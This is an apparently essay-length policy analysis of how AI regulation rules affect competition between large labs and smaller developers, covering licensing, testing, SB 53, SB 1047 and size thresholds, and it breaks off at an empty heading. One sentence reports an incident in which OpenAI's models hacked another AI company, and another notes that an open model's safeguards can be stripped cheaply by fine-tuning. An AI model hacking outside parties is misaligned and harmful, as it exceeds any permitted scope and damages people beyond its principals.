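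The researchers found 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, from ten agencies, that had led to some government response. These had drawn 13,698 comments, of which the researchers kept 2,664 after removing short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns. They used a language model to extract every source that a comment cited, and checked the model's accuracy against about a hundred comments they had labelled by hand. They then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

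Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses, so companies may leave legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

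Tran and colleagues also expected businesses to cite their own work more often than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference. Just 38 of the 779 commenters made 55% of the self-citations, and they included 10 businesses, 13 civil society groups and 9 universities. Papers that had not yet been peer-reviewed made up 64% of businesses' self-citations, compared with 38% of universities'.

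These results count against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with technical references. They are weaker evidence about frontier labs, because the business category includes companies of every kind. The study also did not examine what each citation was for or whether it changed a rule. A company can also influence officials without citing anything. When Anthropic asked California for 15 days to report incidents, it based its argument on "our experience deploying AI models", which legislators could not easily check.

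## Which rules favour large firms most: licensing, testing, transparency or liability?

Altman asked the Senate to require licences, and Amodei asked it to require safety tests. Anthropic later backed transparency laws and wanted developers to share liability for catastrophes. Of these four kinds of rule, licensing probably favours large firms most and transparency least. But licensing also gives a government the most power to stop a dangerous model, so whether it is a good idea doesn't depend only on its effect on competition.

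### Licensing

Much of the cost of preparing a licence application is the same whatever the company's size. Waiting for a decision can cost more. Suppose a licensing office can review ten models a year and developers submit twelve. After three years, six applications are waiting, and the next applicant must wait about seven months for its review to begin. A startup that spends $5 million a month and has nothing else to sell would need about $36 million more from investors to survive the wait. A large lab might lose more money, but it could keep selling its previous model.

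Officials also have more discretion under licensing than under the other rules, because they decide how safe a model must be. A large lab can afford staff who meet those officials regularly and suggest criteria that match its own procedures. It might also persuade them to review updates to licensed models before unknown companies' first models. Startups would then wait longest, though the order would sound reasonable because officials already know the licensed models.

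Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) argues against licensing AI, drawing on its author's experience as chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. Regulators expected broadcasters to provide competition, fairness and a diversity of voices in return for their licences. The industry got these expectations weakened or removed, and the licences came to protect the companies that held them. The article adds that licensing only the most capable models would miss the many smaller open ones, much as radio licensing missed "pirate" stations that broadcast with cheap equipment.

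The comparison with radio is imperfect because an AI regulator could license every model that met its standard. The FCC must turn some applicants away, since two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other.

Brookings instead proposes a new federal agency that would enforce standards on all AI developers. Its example is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet FCC standards because it gave off a weak radio signal. Any toymaker could meet those standards, so this is a good model for protecting the public without limiting market entry. But devices like Elmo carry an FCC certification seal, so the proposal is close to mandatory testing.

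The main argument for licensing is that some harms can't be undone. Fines and lawsuits come too late to stop an epidemic. Licensing also makes the developer show that its model is safe, whereas officials would otherwise have to show that it is dangerous, often with less information than the company has. Requiring a licence to train lets officials block a model before it exists, which matters if the model could cause harm inside the lab. The cost of computing already keeps most companies from building frontier models, so licensing those models may exclude few competitors.

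Suppose licensing costs the public $10 billion a year through higher prices and lost inventions, and a disaster would cost $1 trillion. Licensing is then worthwhile if it cuts the yearly chance of that disaster by more than one percentage point. Nobody has measured any of these figures for AI. The value of licensing depends largely on whether officials can tell dangerous models from safe ones, because an agency that can't would cause delays and prevent little harm.

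### Mandatory testing

Testing costs a large developer only slightly more than a small one. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, the strictest version then under negotiation. The estimate covers extra internal tests, an outside evaluation, technical documents and a quality management system (a company's formal procedures for checking its own work).

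| Training compute | Investment in the model | Outside evaluation | Total compliance cost | Compliance as a share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €101,000 | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €138,000 | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €410,000 | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The largest model costs 33 times as much to build as the smallest, but less than twice as much to test and document. The Future Society called the testing and documentation costs negligible and recommended stricter rules. Its cautious assumptions included San Francisco salaries and a second outside evaluation after a failed first one.

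Even so, the estimate may understate the burden on a small company. About two-thirds of the €61 million investment is a year's pay for a team that costs as much as half of OpenAI's 2022 staff. A company with a tenth of that payroll would invest about €23 million, and the same compliance costs would be 3.5% of that. The price of an outside evaluation is also uncertain, because universities and non-profits were doing this work and their costs did not reflect commercial prices.

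The estimate also leaves out the cost of a delayed release. In the earlier example, a month's delay cost a large lab $50 million, so one day's delay would cost about as much as total compliance for the largest model. Testing delays a release if the developer can't run the tests alongside its other work.

An older dispute shows how an average can hide the cost to new companies. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* (2021) estimated that the EU's original proposal would cost a small or mid-sized business up to €400,000 if it used one "high-risk" AI system. The think tank CEPS, whose study Mueller had drawn on, objected. Its *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain, but said that companies which already had one would not pay the full amount.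 It also called the €31 billion total grossly exaggerated because the total counted all AI spending as high-risk, while CEPS had assumed 10%.

CEPS was right about the total. But according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), European Commission staff went further and left quality systems out of their own assessment, arguing that most AI companies already had them and that counting them would be "misleading". That may be true of the average company, but the omission could still hide a barrier to entry, because new companies are the least likely to have such systems.

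A testing requirement can also cause a shortage of evaluators. An earlier draft of SB 53 required annual outside audits, but lawmakers delayed the start of this requirement to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law dropped the audits. While evaluators are scarce, they will probably prefer a lab that releases several models a year to a startup that releases one. A large lab could also book evaluators far in advance, which would keep competitors waiting even if officials did nothing to favour the large lab.

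Testing alone does not stop the release of a dangerous model, because a company could report a bad result and release the model anyway. Amodei's 2026 proposal would let the government block models that fail. This comes close to licensing, but officials have less discretion if they must publish the test in advance and approve every model that passes.

### Regulatory markets

One way to get more evaluators is to create a market for them. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. Clark is the Anthropic co-founder whom Sacks attacked, but he and Hadfield first published the idea in December 2019, before Anthropic existed.

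Their example is the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The system would work in four steps:

1. The government sets the result it wants, such as high confidence that a model won't help terrorists make biological toxins.
2. A group of government-appointed experts licenses testing companies whose methods can achieve that result.
3. Every frontier developer hires one of the licensed companies, which tries to make the model give dangerous help.
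4. The experts keep checking the testing companies' work, and can suspend or revoke their licences.

Licensed testing companies would compete on cost and efficiency, while the threat of losing their licence would keep them from cutting quality. This competition could help small developers by reducing fees and queues. A testing company could also hold licences in several countries, so a developer would not need a separate review in each.

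The main danger is that developers will choose the most lenient tester. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this risk and cite two cautionary examples. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were legally protected from liability for their mistakes and had no formal government oversight. The aviation regulator's oversight of Boeing's 737 MAX was badly underfunded. They conclude that private regulators work only if the government pays for strong supervision and is willing to punish failures.

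Frontier AI is an especially hard case because testing companies would have so few customers. SB 53 covers roughly five to eight companies, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* If a testing company had three of them as clients, losing one might cost it a third of its income, so it would have a strong reason to keep each client happy. Hadfield and Clark suggest making it easy for developers to switch testers, which encourages competition but also makes a developer's threat to leave more credible.

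They also argue that a government could supervise five or ten private regulators more easily than 1,000 AI companies. That advantage disappears for frontier AI, where there might be as many regulators as labs. Regulatory markets therefore seem better suited to the many businesses that use AI than to the few that build the most powerful models.

### Transparency under SB 53

Transparency rules can be light. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), for example, imposes some duties on every developer that trains a model above a compute threshold and others only on those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

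| Duty | Who must do it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses | Every frontier developer | By release |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Every frontier developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review every year; explain major changes within 30 days |
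| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and describe any outside evaluators' role | Large developers | By release |
| Send the state confidential summaries of risks from using models inside the company | Large developers | Normally every three months |

A company can publish its report on the day it releases the model, so the law adds no waiting period. Officials don't approve the safety framework, which leaves them little discretion. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and made the reports on internal use confidential, according to the California Legislature's analysis. A large lab could easily afford such a fine, though it might still worry about the publicity.

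The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it sounds. The theft of a model's parameters, for example, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, which could happen months after the theft.

New York's RAISE Act is somewhat stricter. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, allows penalties of $3 million for repeat violations and lets regulators write further rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Further rules let officials respond to new dangers, but they also give large labs another chance to lobby, while few startups can follow every proposal.

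Published estimates suggest that transparency laws cost frontier labs little. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, used leading language models to estimate how many hours a frontier lab would need to comply with the RAISE Act. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Rinehart, who writes for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, considered this a heavy burden. But at about $100 an hour, a typical lawyer's wage in one of California's cost estimates, even 2,810 hours would cost a company with $500 million in revenue less than 0.06% of that revenue.

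The estimate covers a version of the bill that included regular outside audits. New York has since brought its law closer to California's, as IAPP's *The new frontier* describes, so the real figure may be lower. Many large labs also do much of this work already, as Anthropic said when it endorsed SB 53.

Official estimates of compliance time are not much more reliable than those from language models. The US Commerce Department expected a proposed reporting rule for advanced AI to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies. Industry groups called this far too low. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) used three language models to make the same estimate and got 280, 380 and 1,140 hours per company for the first year.

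The same number of hours can also cost a small company more. California's economists estimated that a risk assessment under the state's privacy law would take 120 hours and cost $6,768 if a company's own staff did the work. Rinehart points out that many small businesses would have to hire consultants at about $148 an hour, raising the cost to $17,760.

A large lab could exploit a transparency law by asking for more paperwork and a lower size threshold. It could also influence the "industry-consensus best practices" that SB 53 asks large developers to address in their frameworks. But publication can also help startups, which can learn from a larger lab's safety methods without paying to develop them.

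### Liability and insurance

Small companies may escape the largest liability claims because they can't pay them, but the cost of defending against a smaller one could ruin them.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing $1 billion in harm, and a $20 million safeguard would cut that chance to 1%. The safeguard prevents $40 million of harm on average, so it is worth buying. A company with $10 billion would have to pay for the harm in full, so it buys the safeguard. A company with $50 million can't pay more than $50 million, so the safeguard saves it only $2 million on average, and it has a financial reason to take the risk.

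Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Liability alone gives it a cost advantage over the large company and leaves the public less protected. Large labs can be judgment-proof too, since a bad enough disaster would cost more than even the largest could pay.

Compulsory insurance would lead the small company to buy the safeguard. An insurer that covered the full $1 billion would have to charge at least $50 million without the safeguard, but only $10 million with it, so spending $20 million on the safeguard would save the company $40 million in premiums. But the safeguard and insurance together would cost $30 million, which is 60% of the small company's assets and 0.3% of the large company's.

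Insurers could also become gatekeepers, because a company without insurance could not legally operate. They have little experience of AI disasters to base prices on, so they might charge extra for the uncertainty or prefer well-known labs. A large lab that wanted to keep out competitors could ask lawmakers to set the minimum cover very high and defend this as protection for victims.

Large companies can more easily absorb lawsuits over smaller harms. If a successful defence cost $5 million, it would use up a tenth of the small company's assets but hardly affect the large one. The risk of such costs might also discourage investors from backing a startup.

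In *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, Chilson (2025) told a House subcommittee that reducing litigation risk would encourage startups to enter the market. Chilson, who heads AI policy at the pro-innovation Abundance Institute, wants Congress to limit developers' liability when other people misuse a general-purpose model. Litigation risk plausibly deters some startups, but he doesn't estimate how many. The proposed limit would also protect the largest labs, which have the most users and therefore probably the most misuse.

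Chilson also recommends safe harbours, which protect a company from legal claims if it follows specified practices. These could help small companies by making clear exactly what they must do to comply. But if a large lab persuaded Congress to base the safe harbour on the lab's own practices, its competitors would have to copy those practices or face lawsuits that the lab could avoid.

### What Europe's privacy law did to smaller firms

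AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on competition. The closest evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. Companies that handle EU residents' personal data must protect it and let people see, correct and delete it. The maximum fine is 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. A company with €10 million in revenue could therefore be fined twice its revenue, while one with €10 billion could be fined at most 4%.

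*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) studied the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15% for EU visitors. Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, which made the market 17% more concentrated. Suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gained share relative to the others.

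An earlier version of the study by Johnson and colleagues found that websites facing larger penalties dropped more suppliers. This suggests that a rule can favour large firms by making customers cautious, as well as by raising compliance costs. A bank that feared being sued over an AI system might choose OpenAI over a startup, even if the startup obeyed every rule. But Johnson and colleagues recognised that websites might prefer large suppliers because those suppliers had better products.

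Johnson and colleagues report that the overall effect on concentration disappeared by the end of 2018, persisting only among advertising suppliers, the group that regulators scrutinised most. A law's early effects on competition may therefore be a poor guide to its lasting ones.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found a larger effect on entry. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps left when GDPR took effect, and the rate of new app entry fell by 47%.

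The number of successful new apps fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, so the law didn't remove only apps that few people wanted. Developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed, so a rule that discourages apps that look unpromising also prevents some hits. This matters for AI too, since ChatGPT's success surprised much larger companies.

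Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey included only developers who were still in business, so it may understate the effect.

The researchers use a mathematical model of the market to estimate that the GDPR will eventually reduce the benefit people get from apps by about a third. This estimate leaves out the value of better privacy. Apps did become less intrusive, though that trend had already begun before the law. The law's effect is also hard to isolate because it applies to companies anywhere in the world that handle EU residents' data, so the researchers could not easily find unaffected apps for comparison.

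These percentages can't be used to predict how many AI labs a similar law would drive out of the market, because one person can make an app cheaply, while a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The GDPR studies are more relevant to small developers that adapt existing models.

### Ranking the rules

In the table, a rank of 1 means the rule favours large firms most. The ranking assumes that each rule covers companies of every size, and exempting small developers could change the order. The table lists testing with a power to block releases separately from testing without one, and liability with compulsory insurance separately from liability alone.

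| Rule | Favours large firms | Can stop a dangerous model | How firm is the ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 1 | 1 | Fairly firm. Airline and broadcasting regulators protected existing firms, and officials can refuse a licence before harm occurs. They must still recognise the danger. |
| Testing, with power to block | 2 | 2 | Moderate. Costs are mostly fixed, but the gap from licensing depends on how much discretion officials have. |
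| Liability with compulsory insurance | 3 | 3 | Weak. It rests on reasoning about insurers, not on measurements from AI. |
| Liability alone | 4 | 5 | Weak. Legal costs and cautious customers favour large firms, but small firms can escape the biggest claims. |
| Testing, without power to block | 5 | 4 | Moderate on cost, weak on stopping a model. A bad result might persuade a lab to hold back, but need not. |
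| Transparency | 6 | 6 | Fairly firm on cost, because even critics' estimates are low for a large lab. Less firm on stopping a model, because publicity may sometimes work better than the threat of a lawsuit. |

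## Do size thresholds protect smaller AI developers?

Exempting small companies can change how much a rule favours large ones, and most of the laws and proposals that Anthropic has backed include some exemption. At present, these exemptions protect nearly all small AI developers. They give the least protection to the rivals that frontier labs have most reason to worry about, companies just becoming large enough to compete with them.

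### The exchange of August 2026

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Baker had heard this second-hand, and Anthropic denied that Amodei said it. Sacks, who co-hosts the podcast, repeated the accusation of regulatory capture.

Amodei replied on X that Anthropic's proposals slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. As Kahn reports, he pointed out that many rules Anthropic had favoured either exempt companies with low revenue or training costs or apply only to the most advanced models. He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but blamed the cost of computing.

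Sacks answered that any AI agency would be a "DMV for AI", comparing it to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues.

But a queue delays only the companies that must join it. If OpenAI and Anthropic each waited two months for approval while an exempt startup released its model at once, the queue would help the startup. Sacks's argument applies to small developers only if the threshold is low enough to cover them, or if they outgrow it. His other complaint, that Chinese labs would not face the same delays, holds wherever the threshold is set.

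By September, Sacks was arguing that AI companies should be disciplined by product liability rather than an approval regime (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability law doesn't usually exempt small companies, so a startup could be worse off under product liability than under a licensing rule that exempted it.

### Which companies the thresholds catch

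SB 53 places lighter duties on companies that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The full set of duties applies only if the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Anthropic (2026) proposed a different test in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. A covered developer would have to meet both of these conditions:

- It develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, a tenth of California's figure.
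- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The spending condition matters for labs that have raised a lot of money but sell little. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without releasing a product. SB 53 would require little of such a lab even if it trained the most powerful model in the world, whereas Anthropic's framework could cover it in full.

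Nobody outside the labs can say exactly which companies each definition covers, because most labs keep their training compute secret. The table gives rough judgments based on the companies' size and what they have disclosed.

| Company | Full duties under SB 53 | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which owns xAI) | Very likely | Very likely |
| Anthropic | Likely, through its largest models | Yes |
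| Meta | Likely | Yes; one of its 2024 models took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia | Uncertain; their revenue is high enough, but their own models may be too small | Likely |
| Mistral, a French developer | Unlikely | Possible, depending on its revenue and spending |
| Well-funded labs with few sales | No | Only if they spend over $1 billion a year and train a large enough model |

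Under either definition, a startup with 30 employees and $20 million in revenue is far below the threshold for the full duties. Amodei's claim is therefore correct for small companies today, but medium-sized companies are harder cases.

Suppose a software company adapts another developer's open-weight model and earns $600 million a year from an AI coding tool built on it. The original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The framework does not specify whether that compute counts towards the company's total. If it does, the framework would treat the company as a frontier developer even though it has never trained a large model.

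### Regulating companies instead of models

The $1 billion spending figure also appears in an earlier proposal. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should apply to large AI developers as companies, regardless of any single model's properties. For example, they suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Ball later advised the White House on AI and now works at OpenAI.

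They first argue that training compute has weaknesses as a measure of danger. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that improved by learning to reason at length before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though it almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The same model can also perform better when it has more time to think, which doesn't increase its training compute.

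Compute is also hard to measure. Labs often use one model to write training material for another, and a law would have to specify whether the compute used to write that material counts toward the second model's total. It would also have to specify how to count training runs that fail and restart. Two states could answer these questions differently, so the same model might be covered in one and exempt in the other. This is a practical concern now that California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares.

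Some dangers don't come from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which American law regulates largely as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time.

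A high spending threshold appeals to small developers mainly because it exempts them directly. Falling computing costs cannot push a company over it, and legislators can follow a company's budget more easily than its training methods. A large company might split itself into several smaller ones to stay below the threshold, but courts already deal with similar tricks in banking and labour law. Such an attempt would also be easy to spot because only five to ten American companies are near the frontier.

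The serious objection to size thresholds is that a small company could build something dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help make biological weapons, and they have no very good answer for that case. Any exemption for small developers has this problem, because it protects competition by assuming that danger comes mainly from companies with a lot of money.

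Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on what models can do may eventually make sense, as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. Such a threshold would cover a dangerous model from a small company, but the company would lose the protection that a size threshold gives it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that it would discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law.

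### Sacks's objection to 10^25 FLOP

In October 2026, Sacks attacked the lower compute threshold in the draft federal bill that Anthropic was circulating. He said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). The criticism is also relevant to the June framework, because Anthropic's head of federal affairs described the draft as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026)).

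Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, saying that the threshold was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Smaller firms and independent developers would have to pay for safeguards meant for much more capable systems, and richer labs could absorb the cost more easily.

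A fixed compute threshold covers more companies over time as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful floating-point operations (FLOP) a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^25 FLOP then takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million, not counting staff or failed experiments. If the price of computing halved every two years, the same run would cost less than $2 million after six years, which thousands of companies could afford.

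But under the framework, an independent developer who trained a model above the compute threshold would remain exempt until it also had $500 million in AI revenue or a $1 billion research budget. Sacks's warning is persuasive if compute is the only test, but much less so when a developer must also meet one of these financial tests. The warning becomes stronger if AI spreads through the software industry, because a company that adds AI to everything it sells might have to count most of its sales as AI revenue. Adjusting the dollar thresholds for inflation would not fix that.

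Four days after Sacks's second criticism, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish published figures that make 10^25 FLOP look less extreme. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. Much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. By these figures, California's threshold misses most of a leading lab's models from this year. He also said that relying on 10^26 FLOP alone had left the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models hacked another AI company, outside regulation.

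Sacks's figure of 10^27 could still be right for other companies' largest models. In a LessWrong comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov noted that McCandlish's statement is also consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26.

McCandlish argued that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors and so has more models between the two thresholds. If so, Anthropic is asking for a rule that would cover many of its own models that are now exempt, which is a fairly good sign of self-binding. Outsiders can't check the comparison while other labs keep their figures secret. And if Anthropic already has a model above 10^26, the lower threshold would extend its existing obligations to more models, whereas a company like Mistral could come under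 the rules for the first time.

Better algorithms can also let large developers fall below a compute threshold, which is the opposite of the problem that cheaper computing creates. If efficiency tripled every year, matching a model that took 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would take less than 10^25 a little over two years later. Anthropic's framework covers only companies that meet both conditions, so a lab with billions in revenue could then escape it entirely by training efficiently, though Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would still cover that lab.

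### Who can move the threshold

A company planning several years ahead has to consider where the threshold will be by the time the company grows. Under SB 53, a state agency recommends changes to the law's definitions every year, but the legislature decides whether to make them. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Trust but Verify* that one of the choices California still faces is which companies the law should cover.

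Anthropic's framework recommends that a federal agency review the criteria at least annually, with advice from industry and others and safeguards against too much discretion. Regular reviews are sensible because compute is quickly becoming a less useful measure, but they also mean that a startup cannot be sure its exemption will last. A large lab that wanted to burden a particular rival could argue for a threshold just below that rival's size.

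Anthropic's own position shows how much proposed thresholds can change. In 2024 it suggested that officials should be able to raise SB 1047's threshold but not lower it. Less than two years later it recommended a compute threshold one-tenth of California's. Its stated reasons are good, but a startup that had relied on the earlier figure would have been unprepared.

### When a startup outgrows its exemption

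The exemption ends abruptly. Under the framework, a newly covered company would have to publish risk reports every six months, certify its compliance each year, hire an independent evaluator and run a security programme covering its whole development environment. The security programme might cost the most, since it includes protection against spies and disloyal employees.

Suppose all this costs $20 million a year, as in the earlier examples, and a company otherwise keeps 10% of its revenue as profit. At $499 million in revenue, it earns about $50 million. Just above $500 million, its profit drops to about $30 million, and its revenue has to reach $700 million before it earns $50 million again. The same $20 million is 4% of revenue for a company that has just crossed the threshold, but about 0.03% for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, according to Kahn.

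A size threshold spares the smallest firms the burden of compliance, but the largest firms keep their advantage over mid-sized ones. A growing company could respond by selling itself to a lab that already complies, which would leave the market more concentrated. The burden is much smaller under a transparency law like SB 53, because even critics' estimates of its costs are low.

Rules can still affect exempt small firms that build their products on a covered lab's model. The effect on prices should be tiny, since a lab with $65 billion in revenue could recover $20 million in compliance costs by raising prices 0.03%. Delay is a bigger concern. If a rule delays a new model by two months, startups planning to use it have to wait too, although their competitors are usually in the same position.

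### French firms with 49 employees

The best-known evidence on how companies respond to size thresholds comes from France, where many labour laws begin to apply at 50 employees. At that size, a firm had to set up a works council, share profits with its staff and follow stricter procedures for layoffs. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen examined French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that more than twice as many had 49 employees as had 50.

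They used the size of this cluster to estimate what the laws cost. For a firm above the threshold, the burden was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. The whole economy lost 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely to offset the burden. Productive firms stayed smaller than they should have been. Workers lost the most and large firms also lost, while small firms gained, partly because they could hire more cheaply.

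That last result supports Amodei, since the exemption helped small firms against large ones. But some of the firms that clustered at 49 might otherwise have grown into serious competitors, which supports his critics.

The percentages don't apply to AI. They depend on French wages and on thousands of ordinary firms near the threshold, whereas only a handful of AI developers have revenue near $500 million. An AI company also has much more to gain from growing. Anthropic's revenue rose more than sevenfold in under eight months of 2026. At that rate, a company would grow from $500 million to $700 million in little more than a month, so it would be unlikely to turn away customers to avoid a $20 million cost.

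Labs are more likely to cluster just below the compute threshold, because they choose the size of each training run in advance. For this reason, Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to keep models just under the limit and regulators to respond with audits. A lab that stopped at 9 × 10^24 FLOP might lose little performance and avoid every duty in the framework.

In 2019, France softened many of its size thresholds so that a duty begins only after a firm has stayed above the limit for five years in a row. That delay would be far too long for frontier AI, where a company can go from obscurity to the frontier in less than five years. Legislators could instead phase in the expensive duties over a year or so and require incident reports and basic safety tests from the start.

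## Would licensing shut out open-weight and academic models?

Licensing need not shut out open-weight models, but a carelessly written licence easily could. Some duties that are easy for a closed lab are impossible for a developer that has let the public download its model. Universities mostly train models too small for these laws to cover, so the main danger to them is losing powerful open models to study.

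### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

A lab can train a closed model to refuse when someone asks for help breaking into a power station's computers. The lab can also notice repeated attempts and close the account. If people find a way around the refusals, the lab can fix the model or withdraw it.

An open-weight developer can also train its model to refuse, but it loses control once people download the weights (the model's parameters). It can't recall their copies or see what they ask the model, and they can retrain the model to stop refusing. In a report on Chinese AI, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put the cost of stripping the safeguards from one highly capable open model at a few thousand dollars in computing.

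A rule can be worded identically for every developer and still favour closed labs. For example, Anthropic could easily meet a requirement to be able to withdraw a model at any time, but that requirement would in effect ban open weights.

### Shutdown and modified versions under SB 1047

California lawmakers rewrote SB 1047 several times in 2024, partly to address complaints from open-source developers. The April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required developers to be able to shut a model down promptly. A full shutdown meant stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". The bill did not limit "a person" to the developer, so a strict reading would include copies on other people's computers. A developer was exempt only if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its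 model had dangerous capabilities.

In June, amendments limited the duty to copies that the developer controlled. In its analysis of the amended bill, *SB 1047* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection assured the open-source community that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". An open-weight developer could now comply by switching off its own copies, but the amendments gave up most of the protection, since everyone else's copies would keep running. The final bill partly made up for this by requiring operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model.

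Modified versions caused more trouble. People often adapt an open model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. The April version treated a fine-tuned copy as a derivative of the original, however much anyone had changed it. Before releasing a model it had not shown to be safe, a developer would have needed reasonable safeguards to prevent anyone from using the model or a derivative to cause a disaster. The developer would therefore have been responsible for changes made by strangers.

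The June amendments passed this responsibility to whoever did the fine-tuning, but only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The committee doubted that the original developer could guarantee the safety of every version fine-tuned with less. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. According to OpenAI, fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples. The committee put that at roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one for every 65 million used to train GPT-4.

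In August, lawmakers added a second condition, that the fine-tuning must cost more than $10 million. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for one of the bill's sponsors, explains that anyone who spent less had no duties as a developer. This protected nearly every hobbyist, startup and university that adapts open models. The original developer still had to consider what others might do with its model, but it now owed "reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance". The developer could show care by testing how easily people could make the model dangerous.

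However, the final wording was muddled. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a fine-tuned copy seems to count as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Lawmakers probably did not intend to exclude cheaper fine-tuning that removes safeguards, but a literal reading does.

### Liability and approval

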